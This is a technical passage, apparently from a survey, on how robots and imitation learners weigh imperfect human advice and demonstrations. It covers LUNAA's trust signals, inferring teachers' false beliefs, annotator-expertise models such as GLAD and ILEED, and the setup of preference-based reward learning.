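rt = 1 − (RT − RT_min)/(RT_max − RT_min), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

A camera also records the person's face, and software estimates the intensity of individual facial muscle movements in each frame. LUNAA adds up the changes between frames and rescales them in the same way, so that more movement means less certainty. It then averages or multiplies the two scores, and averages the result with earlier scores for the same advice. Unlike the other two signals, b can expose bad advice in the first episode.

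The robot's trust in a piece of advice is the smallest of the three values, min(c, o, b), so one low signal is enough to make it distrust the advice. Scherf and colleagues call this combination conservative. It protects the robot from errors that only one signal can detect, but a false alarm in any signal can make the robot distrust good advice.

### How the robot mixes advice with what it has learned

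The robot learns its own action values from the reward throughout training, whether or not it follows the advice. It also builds a model of the advice, so it can keep using the advice when the person says nothing. Each time someone recommends an action, the model adds 0.1 or the advice's certainty, b, whichever is smaller, to that action's score. Scherf and colleagues intended this to give confident advice more weight, but because of the cap, all advice with a certainty of 0.1 or more counts equally.

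LUNAA also gives the robot a degree of confidence in its own policy, q, which is the same in every state. It starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1, beginning at an episode the designer chooses. The robot calculates

β = max(1 − trust, q)

and, under the paper's Algorithm 1, follows the advice model with probability 1 − β. Otherwise it uses its own action values, with an occasional random action for exploration. When a person is actively advising it, the robot rejects the advice with probability β. In a state where it has never received advice, it relies on its own values alone. One equation in the paper gives β as the probability of following the advice model, which would make the robot follow advice more often the less it trusted it. This appears to be a slip, since Algorithm 1 and the rejection rule both go the other way.

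Substituting the formula for trust shows that the probability of following advice is the smallest of c, o, b and 1 − q. Suppose advice has a consistency of 0.6 and scores higher on the other two signals. The robot follows the advice 60% of the time when q is 0.2, 30% of the time when q is 0.7, and never when q is 1. The baseline in the experiments, T-SC, uses only the rising confidence q, so it discounts advice about grasping and advice about boxes at the same rate.

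### One badly advised state in a gridworld

Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA on a simulated 4-by-5 grid. The agent earned 100 points for reaching a goal, lost 100 for entering a fire and lost 1 for any other step. An episode ended after 15 steps if the agent had reached neither a goal nor a fire. During the first 20 episodes, a simulated teacher gave correct advice in every state but one.

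In the inconsistent condition, the teacher chose at random among the three wrong actions in the bad state. LUNAA used only consistency and best return here, and learned significantly faster than both T-SC and an agent without advice. Consistency suits this kind of error well because, once the history holds ten pieces of random advice, there is about a 77% chance that no action makes up more than half of them, in which case all three wrong actions score 0.

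In the consistent condition, the teacher always recommended "up" in the bad state. This version of LUNAA did no better than T-SC (p = 0.605), and both learned significantly more slowly than the agent without advice. Bad advice in a single state was enough to make learning slower than with no advice, even though the advice in every other state was correct.

The consistency of "up" is 1, so the error could show only in the best return. But, as in the cup task, a wrong step that the agent later corrects barely lowers that return. Once the agent has entered a fire, the scale spans nearly 200 points, and a two-step detour through "up" lowers the return by only 2, so "up" still scores about 0.99. Algorithm 1 adds to the problem because the robot records the advice before deciding whether to follow it. An episode in which it ignored "up" and reached the goal can therefore still raise the stored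 return for "up".

Scherf and colleagues then added simulated signs of doubt. They gave wrong advice a certainty score between 0 and 0.2 and correct advice a score between 0.8 and 1, but swapped the two ranges in 5% of cases. With this signal, LUNAA learned from the consistently wrong teacher significantly faster than T-SC, the version without signs of doubt, and the agent without advice.

They also varied how often the signal was mistaken. When half of the correct advice looked doubtful, LUNAA still learned faster than the agent without advice. When half of the wrong advice looked certain, it learned more slowly. An agent that discards good advice can still learn from reward, but following bad advice leads it away from the experience it needs. The repair therefore depends on teachers showing doubt when they are wrong.

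### What the colour-sorters' advice looked like to the robot

In one version of the colour experiment, participants never learned whether the robot had sorted an object correctly, while in the other they found out after each episode. Scherf and colleagues recorded the advice from both versions and replayed it to learning agents during the agents' first eight episodes, after which the agents continued without new advice. LUNAA again used only consistency and best return, and it learned significantly faster than both T-SC and an agent without advice. The paper reports medians of 4.6 for LUNAA and 5.3 for T-SC but gives no unit, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

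This seems to contradict the gridworld result, since a person who sorts by colour makes a consistent error, and LUNAA could not handle consistent errors there without signs of doubt. The difference probably lies in how the robot's state was defined. The state did not include colour, only the gripper's position and whether the arm held nothing, a light object or a heavy one, which made 12 states.

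If heavy objects come in both colours, a person who sorts by colour sends heavy orange objects to one box and heavy blue ones to the other. The robot is in the same state in both cases, so the advice appears to contradict itself. If the colours are evenly mixed, each box gets half of the advice and both have a consistency of 0. The robot then ignores the advice about boxes and learns the right box from reward. Advice about grasping is the same for every object, so its consistency stays high.

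Adding colour to the robot's state would make the advice easier to predict but the error harder to detect. The robot would then see that a heavy orange object always gets the same advice, so its consistency would be 1 whether the advised box was right or wrong. Consistency detects a wrong sorting rule only if the rule uses a feature that the robot's state leaves out.

The best return was probably also more informative than in the gridworld. A robot that drops an object in the wrong box loses 10 points and cannot make up for the mistake. If an episode consists of sorting one object, the best return for that advice stays at −10, while the best return for the correct box reaches 10, unless the robot moves away from the wrong box before letting go of the object. The experiment supports varying trust by state, but the kind of error it tested was fairly easy to detect from the robot's state and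 reward.

### Confident and hesitant errors

Signs of doubt would be most useful when a teacher's errors are consistent. But in the version without outcome feedback, participants chose a box slightly faster than they gave other advice (median response times were 1.60 and 1.81 seconds). They had a simple rule and applied it without hesitation. A robot that treated slow responses as a sign of doubt would have attributed slightly more doubt to the useful advice than to the advice about boxes.

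When participants learned the outcome of each episode, they took significantly longer to give advice about the box than to give other advice. The failures probably made them question the colour rule. Showing teachers the results of their advice may therefore make them hesitate over some wrong advice they would otherwise give confidently, so a robot has a better chance of noticing the error.

In a further experiment, Scherf and colleagues told participants that the robot sorted objects by weight into boxes marked light, medium and heavy, but did not give the thresholds. Participants first practised with objects full of feathers or stones. They then advised on those objects and on unfamiliar ones, which held screws, a mixture of feathers and stones, or a different amount of stones. The median response time was 2.56 seconds for choosing a box for an unfamiliar object, 1.17 for a familiar one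 and 1.27 for reaching and grasping.

This clear difference is between familiar and unfamiliar objects. It does not show that people took longer when their advice was wrong. The scores that LUNAA derived from the delays also discounted advice much less than those in the simulation. The median certainty score from response time was 0.83 for unfamiliar objects and 1.0 for familiar ones. After averaging with the facial score, the value for unfamiliar objects was 0.90. A robot limited only by that score would still follow the advice nine times out of ten, whereas in the gridworld most wrong advice had a score below 0.2. The experiments therefore do not show that real signs of doubt would correct consistent errors as the simulated ones did.

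Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice. Scherf and colleagues left out seven participants whose beards interfered with the measurements. The remaining participants moved their faces slightly more when sorting unfamiliar objects than familiar ones, but after rescaling, most advice still counted as certain. Nine people had higher certainty scores for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones.

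*Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche et al., 2024) later examined these signals in more detail, recording 27 people as they decided which of two fruits was heavier or which of two images contained more dots. After each answer, the participants reported how certain they were. A classifier that used only response time matched these reports 71.3% of the time, and one that used only facial expressions matched them 56.3% of the time. Ten people who watched the recordings averaged 69.6%. The best combination of response time with face, gaze, head movement and voice reached 72.5%, hardly more than response time alone.

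The averages hide large differences between people. For one participant, response time identified uncertainty with 88.8% accuracy, while the face did worse than guessing, at 47.2%. For another, the face gave 82.0% and response time 62.9%. A robot would probably need to learn how each teacher shows doubt. Even then, it would detect only what the teacher feels unsure about. Scherf and colleagues caution that uncertainty is often related to wrong answers but is not the same as being wrong. A teacher who has never questioned the colour rule has no doubt about it for the robot to detect.

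### Inferring the wrong rule

The robot could try to work out what such a teacher believes instead of lowering its trust in them. A person who sorts by colour acts sensibly on a false belief. If the robot can identify that belief, it can predict where the advice will be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that the robot can see colours and considers two possible rules for the teacher, sorting by weight or by colour. It initially gives the colour rule a 10% probability and assumes that people follow their own rule 95% of the time. Objects on which the two rules agree provide no evidence about which one the teacher uses. When the rules disagree and the advice follows colour, the odds of the colour rule rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. The probability of the colour rule is 68% after one such object and 98% after two.

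Consistent errors are therefore easy for this approach to handle, although they were hard for LUNAA. The robot can also apply what it has inferred to states it has not experienced, whereas LUNAA has to collect evidence separately in each state. The robot still needs the reward to learn that weight is the correct criterion, because the advice reveals only which rule the teacher is using. If colour is not among the possibilities the robot considers, it can only treat the advice as noise or choose some other wrong explanation.

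Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a general version of this inference for people's own choices. Their model assumes that a person in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α·EU(a)), where EU is the expected utility of the action given what the person believes. At α = 0 the choices are random, and as α grows the person chooses the best-looking action more reliably. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to a whole description of the person, θ, which includes their preferences, their beliefs and the amount of noise in their choices:

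P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The model also includes temptation. A person may discount a reward d steps away by the factor 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby rewards disproportionately attractive and can lead them to abandon their plans. Some of the modelled people foresee this and avoid places that would tempt them, while others do not.

In one of their examples, a person walks through a small town with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. The person takes a long route and ends up at the café. A model that assumes the person has full knowledge could explain the detour as a way to avoid passing a doughnut shop. But the noodle shop is closed, and if the person didn't know that, they may have preferred noodles and settled for the café. The same path supports different conclusions about what the person likes, depending on what they believed. Their model keeps both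 explanations and assigns each a probability.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with those of human judges. Forty people wrote explanations for the route to the café, and another 31 for a route that ended at the farther of the two doughnut shops. In both cases, the model and the judges agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation, and false beliefs ranked above temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person really preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with an even split.

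These comparisons show that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but they don't show that either is right about the person's preferences. Evans and colleagues name a better standard than human judgement as one of the priorities for further work. The method also assumes that people act almost optimally given their beliefs and biases, and that the designer has listed the relevant beliefs and biases in advance. In a town with four places to eat, the list is short enough for the computer to check every combination.

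### Users who misjudge how a machine moves

The teachers who sorted by colour were wrong about the goal. A robot that knows a teacher sorts by colour can work out which advice to ignore, but it cannot learn the right box from that advice, because the advice contains no information about weight. Someone steering a machine may instead know the goal but misjudge what the controls do. The robot can then often infer what the person was trying to do and do it for them.

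Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such mistaken beliefs from the person's actions. The *dynamics* of a system are the rules by which an action in one state leads to the next. Their method assumes that the user acts almost optimally under an internal version of the dynamics, T, which may differ from the real one. The probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′),

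where the sum runs over all actions a′. The value Q(s,a) is the reward the user expects from an action, plus the discounted value of the states they expect to follow:

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

The algorithm searches for the T that makes the user's observed actions most probable on tasks where the reward is known. It can then assist the user on a new task without knowing the goal. It uses T to predict where the user expects an action to lead, then carries out the action whose actual result comes closest to that.

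The method needs several training tasks with different goals. With only one, a T in which every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the user did. Reddy and colleagues also found that an algorithm that had to learn the reward and the false belief together did better than chance but much worse than their method, which learns the belief from tasks with known rewards. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result that behaviour alone is not enough to deduce both what people want and how their reasoning departs from the ideal.

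In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a training task. Without help, participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that a slower version of the game, with weaker forces, explained their actions better than the real one. With assistance based on this model, they succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

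The improvement doesn't prove that participants believed in weaker forces. Assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would also help someone who understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows human users' true beliefs, so they could check the method directly only with simulated users. One simulated user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, and the algorithm correctly inferred that mistake.

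The participants made similar enough mistakes that one model could be used for all of them. Each person received assistance from a model trained on earlier participants, and a model later trained on that person's own unassisted play turned out the same. A designer who knows a common misconception may therefore be able to correct for it before a new user makes a mistake.

In another simulation, Reddy and colleagues created two users who confused the four direction buttons on a grid of 49 cells. One made the same confusion everywhere, for example by expecting "left" to move down. The other's errors varied by state, with a possibly different confusion in each cell. The algorithm recovered the uniform confusion much more easily. This is to be expected, because it had to identify the meaning of only four buttons rather than up to 196 combinations of button and cell.

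The comparison shows that a learner can correct a state-dependent error when a single belief explains it. The colour rule produces right advice for some objects and wrong advice for others, but all of it follows from one belief. Similarly, the teacher who does not know a robot arm's joint limits is wrong only in certain positions, and always for that reason. When a person has unrelated misunderstandings in different parts of a task, no single belief explains the errors, and the learner may do better to lower its trust in the person's advice on each part separately. In the continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues estimated beliefs with at most seven adjustable parameters. They note that larger models would need stronger assumptions about which beliefs are plausible.

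### Beliefs that leave something out

Lang and Forré (2025) apply the idea to evaluations in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They propose that a learner should treat a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. They describe behaviour by a list of features, each with a weight for how much the person cares about it. The behaviour's true value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by its weight. The rating is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the person believes are present. A learner that knows those beliefs can infer the weights from the ratings.

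Suppose the teacher who does not know the joint limits values reaching the target at 1 point and would value forcing a joint past its limit at −5. A movement that does both has a true value of −4, but the teacher doesn't notice the overrun and rates the movement 1. A learner that knows the teacher misses overruns will not conclude that they are harmless, but it can't learn from the ratings how bad they are if the teacher never notices one. If the arm once jams visibly as it reaches the target and the teacher rates that movement −4, the learner can work out the missing −5 and apply it to the overruns that went unnoticed.

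Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ratings determine the true values if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything the evaluator observes, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Their basic theory assumes that the learner knows these beliefs exactly, which they regard as unrealistic. They show that a less exact model of the beliefs is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI systems, but have not tested this experimentally.

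A learner can also try to change the teacher's belief. The colour-sorters who saw the outcomes had some chance to correct themselves, but they had to work out for themselves why the failures happened. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studies statements in which a robot tells its teacher what it has understood. These statements address the teacher's false beliefs about what the robot knows, which can lead the teacher to choose unhelpful examples. The paper describes an earlier study with human participants, which found that people taught more informatively when the robot chose statements that took the teachers' possible cognitive biases into account.

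*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that estimates from a person's demonstrations which features of the task they taught reliably and which they left unclear. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements that differ in the unclear features. This should work well when a teacher has neglected something they understand, such as how far the arm should stay from a fragile object. It is less suited to the sorting task, because a person convinced that colour is the right sorting rule would probably answer the new questions by colour too.

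## Demonstrators who are each skilled at a different part of a task

A second teacher who sorted by weight would put some objects in a different box from the teacher who sorts by colour, and the robot could tell from the disagreement that one of them was wrong. Without a reward, it could only compare the teachers with one another, so it could not tell which. Agreement is still some evidence that an action is right, because people who know the right action tend to choose the same one, while people who are guessing tend to choose different wrong ones. Statisticians used this idea to grade observers long before anyone applied it to robots.

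### Grading observers without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess at each observer's error rates and uses it to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient. It then recalculates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The error rates depend on the observer and the true answer, but not on how hard the case is.

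Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty. In their model, GLAD, a labeller with skill α labels an image of ease β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

Ease is always positive. As it approaches 0, even a skilled labeller's accuracy falls toward chance. A labeller with negative skill is usually wrong, and GLAD in effect reverses that person's labels.

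In one simulation, 50 labellers judged 1,000 images. Everyone was right on the easy half. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but the ratio must have been the reverse, since a majority of people who are each right 95% of the time would almost never be wrong. Another test used 160 real photographs, and the task was to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for a majority vote.

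GLAD still ranks the labellers in the same order on every image, so it cannot describe two people with different strengths. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues) removed this restriction by describing each image as a list of attributes and each annotator as a list of weights on them. One annotator may be good at telling ducks from geese, and another at telling ducks from grebes. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) also lets an annotator's accuracy vary with the data.

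### How ILEED estimates expertise

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method for *imitation learning*, in which a program learns from demonstrations without any reward. The vectors of Welinder and colleagues inspired the method. Demonstrations are harder to compare than image labels because two demonstrators may never visit the same state, and even the best policy may choose among several actions.

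ILEED represents each state s by a vector f(s), which can be read as the skills that matter there, and each demonstrator i by a vector ω_i of how good they are at those skills. The demonstrator's expertise in the state is

ρ(s,i) = σ(f(s)·ω_i),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The demonstrator then chooses action a with probability

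ρ(s,i) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ(s,i)) / |A|,

where π* is the best policy and |A| is the number of actions. Someone with an expertise of 1 follows the best policy, and someone with an expertise of 0 picks at random. For continuous actions, such as the movement of a robot arm, lower expertise means a wider spread around the best policy's choices.

ILEED uses data that identify who gave each demonstration. It estimates π*, f and ω together by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the values that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions fit the current policy is assigned a higher expertise, which gives their actions more influence on the policy. If every expertise is fixed at 1, the method becomes *behavioural cloning*, which reproduces the demonstrators' average behaviour.

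Beliaev and colleagues illustrate this with three states, three actions and two demonstrators. The percentages below are the probabilities of the three actions.

| State vector | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 80 / 10 / 10 | 80 / 10 / 10 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| (1, 1) | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 |
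| (0, 1) | 10 / 10 / 80 | 30 / 30 / 40 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 20 / 20 / 60 |

ILEED can recover the best policy in all three states. It assigns demonstrator 1 the vector (50, −1.79), which gives an expertise of almost exactly 1 in the first two states and 0.14 in the third. Demonstrator 2 gets the same numbers in reverse order.

### One expert against two novices

When expertise varies by state, one skilled demonstrator can outweigh a less skilled majority. Suppose there are four actions, exactly one of which is correct, and three demonstrators whose expertise in this state is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first goes left and the other two go right, left is more likely to be correct.

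An expertise of 0.9 gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925 and each wrong action 0.025. An expertise of 0.1 gives the correct action 0.325 and each wrong action 0.225. If left is correct, the three choices together have a probability of 0.925 × 0.225 × 0.225, or about 0.047. If right is correct, the probability is 0.025 × 0.325 × 0.325, or about 0.0026. The evidence therefore favours left by about 18 to 1.

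Now suppose each of the three demonstrators is the expert in a different room, with an expertise of 0.9 there and 0.1 in the other two. A learner that keeps one number per person gives everyone the average, 0.37. For each demonstrator, the correct action then has a probability of 0.525 and each incorrect action 0.158, so two votes for going right beat one for going left by about 3 to 1. In any room where the two novices agree, the learner therefore follows them, even if the expert disagrees.

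### Three rooms with one expert each

Beliaev and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with simulated demonstrators in three small grid-world rooms joined end to end. The agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door in one room, pass through a narrow gap in a strip of lava in another, and simply reach a green square in the last. Each demonstrator always followed a pre-trained policy in one room. In the other two, it followed that room's policy with probability β and otherwise acted at random. The scores below are average rewards over the three rooms, with a maximum of 1.

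| β | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.10, ILEED scored well above every demonstrator, which it could do only by combining different demonstrators' skills. By β = 0.50, it no longer outscored the best demonstrator. At β = 1.00, where all the demonstrations were expert, it scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator scored 0.94. Behavioural cloning scored 0.88 on the same data, so most of that gap probably comes from imitation itself rather than from the estimates of expertise. At every β, ILEED failed mostly in the room with the locked door.

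The best evidence for state-dependent expertise comes from tests of ILEED with a part removed. At β = 0.01, the full method scored 0.70. A version with one expertise value per demonstrator scored 0.19, and a version that kept the state vectors but ignored who gave each demonstration scored 0.10, the same as behavioural cloning. At β = 0.20, the one-value version came much closer to the full method, scoring 0.74 against 0.86.

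The experiment closely fits ILEED's assumptions. The simulated novices made random errors, as the model assumes, and went on to the next room after failing in the current one, so every demonstrator supplied data in every room. A real novice who couldn't open the door would leave no record of how they handled lava. Although the simulation fixed the true expertise in each room, Beliaev and colleagues did not compare it with the values ILEED recovered, which they list as a limitation. The scores show that the fitted model led to a good policy, but not whether it correctly estimated who was skilled in which room.

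### Where one value per demonstrator was enough

In the paper's other three experiments, letting expertise vary by state did not improve performance, so Beliaev and colleagues reported results with one expertise value per demonstrator.

Some of those results are strong. In a grid world with moving obstacles, one simulated demonstrator followed a good policy 99% of the time and nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 and behavioural cloning scored 0.18. On recordings of six people steering a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across different subsets of the data. The strongest competing imitation method averaged 61.6%, and both methods reached 78.0% with all the recordings. In chess endgames, ILEED estimated the expertise of five groups of players without using their ratings. The estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933 but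 ranked the groups correctly.

The first experiment gave each grid-world demonstrator the same skill in every state, so there was no variation for the state vectors to capture. The chess players and robot operators were real people who presumably had strengths and weaknesses, but perhaps they differed mostly in overall skill. The case for state-dependent expertise in ILEED therefore rests on a single simulation, which was designed so that skill varied by state.

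### Good policy, poor demonstrators, or the reverse

A demonstrator who goes left 55% of the time might be a poor follower of a policy that always goes left, or a better follower of a policy that is itself hesitant. With four actions, take two demonstrators who go left 55% and 40% of the time and split their other choices evenly. Two explanations fit them equally well:

| Policy's probability of left | Expertise of first demonstrator | Expertise of second demonstrator |
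|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 62.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

More data from the same state would not help, since both rows predict the same actions. A nearly perfect demonstrator would limit the problem, because the second row doubles everyone's expertise, which is impossible for anyone above 0.5.

This ambiguity does less harm if the learner always takes the most probable action, because mixing a policy with uniform random choice keeps its actions in the same order of probability. It matters more for a learner that copies the probabilities, and for anyone who wants to use the expertise values as a measure of trust.

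Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can find the true policy if two conditions hold. First, every state's vector must be a weighted sum of other states' vectors, so that a demonstrator's expertise in one state constrains their expertise in others. Second, it must be impossible to change the policy in that state and still find, for every demonstrator, one skill vector that fits both that state and the states in its sum. The second condition is easier to meet with more demonstrators, because a false explanation has to fit each of them.

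In the example with three states, the middle vector, (1, 1), is the sum of the other two. Suppose a learner wrongly concluded that the best policy in the first state picks the first action 92% of the time instead of 80%. To explain demonstrator 1's actual choices, it would have to lower its estimate of that person's expertise in that state to 0.8, which means changing the 50 in their skill vector to about 1.4. Their estimated expertise in the middle state would then be σ(1.4 − 1.79), or about 0.4, and the model would predict that they choose the first action there about 20% of the time. They never choose it there, which contradicts the learner's explanation.

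The proof assumes that the learner knows the state vectors. In practice, ILEED has to learn them from the same demonstrations, and Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult, particularly if the demonstrators have not explored all the states.

### Errors that every source shares

Comparing sources cannot reveal a mistake that they all make in the same state. If three people all sort by colour, they agree about every object, and the most probable explanation under ILEED is that all three are experts. As with source B's repeated labels, further agreement strengthens the wrong conclusion, even when it comes from different people.

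ILEED can favor an error that several demonstrators share, even when another demonstrator is correct. Suppose a state has four actions and three demonstrators each visit it ten times. The first always goes left, which is correct, and the other two always go right. ILEED has to treat one side as random, because a random chooser is the worst demonstrator it can represent. Treating the pair as random means attributing 20 choices to chance, each with probability 1/4, while treating the first demonstrator as random means attributing only ten. The wrong answer is therefore favored by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, unless the state vectors link this state to others where the first demonstrator has proved more reliable.

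In the earlier example, two novices with a known expertise of 0.1 went right by chance. Here the learner has to estimate the novices' expertise from their choices, and their consistency makes them look skilled. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) criticises a version of GLAD for more than two categories on similar grounds, because that version treats all wrong labels as equally likely, which is seldom realistic.

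With two possible answers, GLAD has a further ambiguity, because reversing every true label and the sign of every labeller's skill does not change the probability of the observed labels. Whitehill and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming in advance that most labellers are better than chance, which the labels cannot confirm.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, a method which assumes that every demonstrator mixes a good behaviour with a bad one, and that the bad one can be systematic rather than random. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each combination of state and action. A combination that comes mostly from the more expert demonstrators is probably good. But the data alone don't show which behaviour is the good one, since a person who shows the first behaviour 70% of the time shows the second 30% of the time. LEOS-IL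 therefore needs an expert to judge at least one example. On simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the good part of the data, even when that part made up 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's contribution.

A single query is enough only because the model assumes that there are two behaviours and that the bad one is the same for every demonstrator. LEOS-IL scores each combination of state and action separately, but it learns those scores from differences in the demonstrators' overall expertise. In the three rooms, the demonstrators' overall expertise did not differ, because each was expert in one of the three rooms. When overall expertise is equal, the score cancels out of the formula that links it to the demonstrators' identities, so the method cannot learn it.

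### One trust score per teacher

Evaluative feedback raises the same difficulty. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, combine "good" and "bad" labels from several trainers into a reward, without any other reward to check them against. Each trainer has one trust score. With an even starting assumption, it equals

(agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2),

where an agreement means that the trainer's label matched the combined verdict. Each verdict counts in proportion to how clear-cut it was.

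At first the verdict is close to a vote weighted by trust. As evidence accumulates, the system shifts toward Bayes' rule, which gives a reliable minority more influence. If a trainer with a trust of 0.9 says "good" and two with a trust of 0.6 say "bad", the weighted vote is 1.2 to 0.9 for "bad". Under Bayes' rule, the odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1 for "good".

In a simulation with 50 trainers and 1,000 questions, the combined method was almost always the most accurate of the four tested. Guo and colleagues then used five simulated trainers to teach an agent to cross a 10-by-10 grid. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of the trainers are better than chance. Each simulated trainer also had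 the same accuracy on every question.

If accuracy varies by state, the majority has to be reliable in each state, not just overall. Suppose one of five trainers has agreed with 18 clear verdicts, for a trust of 0.95. The agent then enters an area that only this trainer understands, and the other four confidently share a wrong belief about it. After six more verdicts, the expert's trust has fallen to 19/26, or 0.73, while the other four have gained trust by agreeing on the wrong answer. The expert's lower score also applies when the agent returns to the rest of the grid.

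MTIRL can revisit old labels. When the agent returns to a state-action pair, the system asks the trainers again with a probability of 1 minus its confidence in the earlier verdict. This works well when the trainers were divided, but a unanimous mistake produces high confidence and is rarely reviewed. *The Expertise Problem* describes what is missing from systems that learn from several people, namely information about how the reliability of feedback depends on both the teacher and the part of the task. Label audits and choosing which teacher to ask can provide this information, but they require extra resources.

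### Mixed-quality robot demonstrations

Robot learning now depends on large collections of demonstrations, mostly from people who steer the robot by remote control. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most approaches to mixed-quality data rate it at a level such as the whole trajectory. This is coarser than ILEED's rating. In the three-room example, every demonstrator's trajectory would be one third expert and two thirds poor, so weighting by trajectory would give them all the same weight.

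The ratings are coarse for practical reasons. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) rates each recorded action by how much training on it reduces the error on a separate set of validation demonstrations. This set is a trusted reference that ILEED lacks, and in principle the ratings could show exactly where a demonstrator is good. But individual ratings are noisy, so the method combines all those from the same trajectory, which also hides differences within it.

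Other recent methods assess the parts of a demonstration separately. *LOPAL* (2026) assigns a quality value to every sample in a demonstration, based on measurements such as broken constraints or the smoothness of the motion, and lets a person correct the robot while it carries out what it has learned. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) learns from retries within demonstrations and gives less weight to segments that contain mistakes. Neither method judges quality by agreement between demonstrators, so both could in principle detect an error that everyone makes, as long as it shows up in the measurements or leads to a retry. They would miss an error that does neither, such as a smooth movement to the wrong box.

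Tests with artificial noise reveal little about the errors real demonstrators make. *AWLS* (2026) created its poor demonstrations by adding random disturbances to an expert's actions, and cautions that real operators hesitate, grasp again, pause and take indirect paths. ILEED's three-room experiment has the same weakness.

Even a reliable estimate of quality is not enough to decide which demonstrations to use. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that filtering by quality improved policies trained on several mixed-quality datasets. In a task called TuckBox, however, filtering made policies worse because the higher-quality demonstrations taught a strategy that failed easily when the robot used it.

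## Preference labels that fail on particular pairs of clips

Someone who lacks the skill to demonstrate a task with a robot arm may still be able to say which of two attempts went better. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, the teacher provides only judgements of this kind, called preference labels. Each label compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the learner infers a reward function from many labels. Errors therefore occur on pairs of clips, and a teacher who judges most pairs well may still fail on certain kinds, such as pairs of clips that look almost alike.

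### Learning a reward from comparisons

The learner's *reward model* is usually a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. Adding up its predictions over a clip τ gives the clip's predicted return, Ĝ(τ). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two predicted returns into the probability that the teacher prefers the first clip:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp Ĝ(τ₁) / (exp Ĝ(τ₁) + exp Ĝ(τ₂)).

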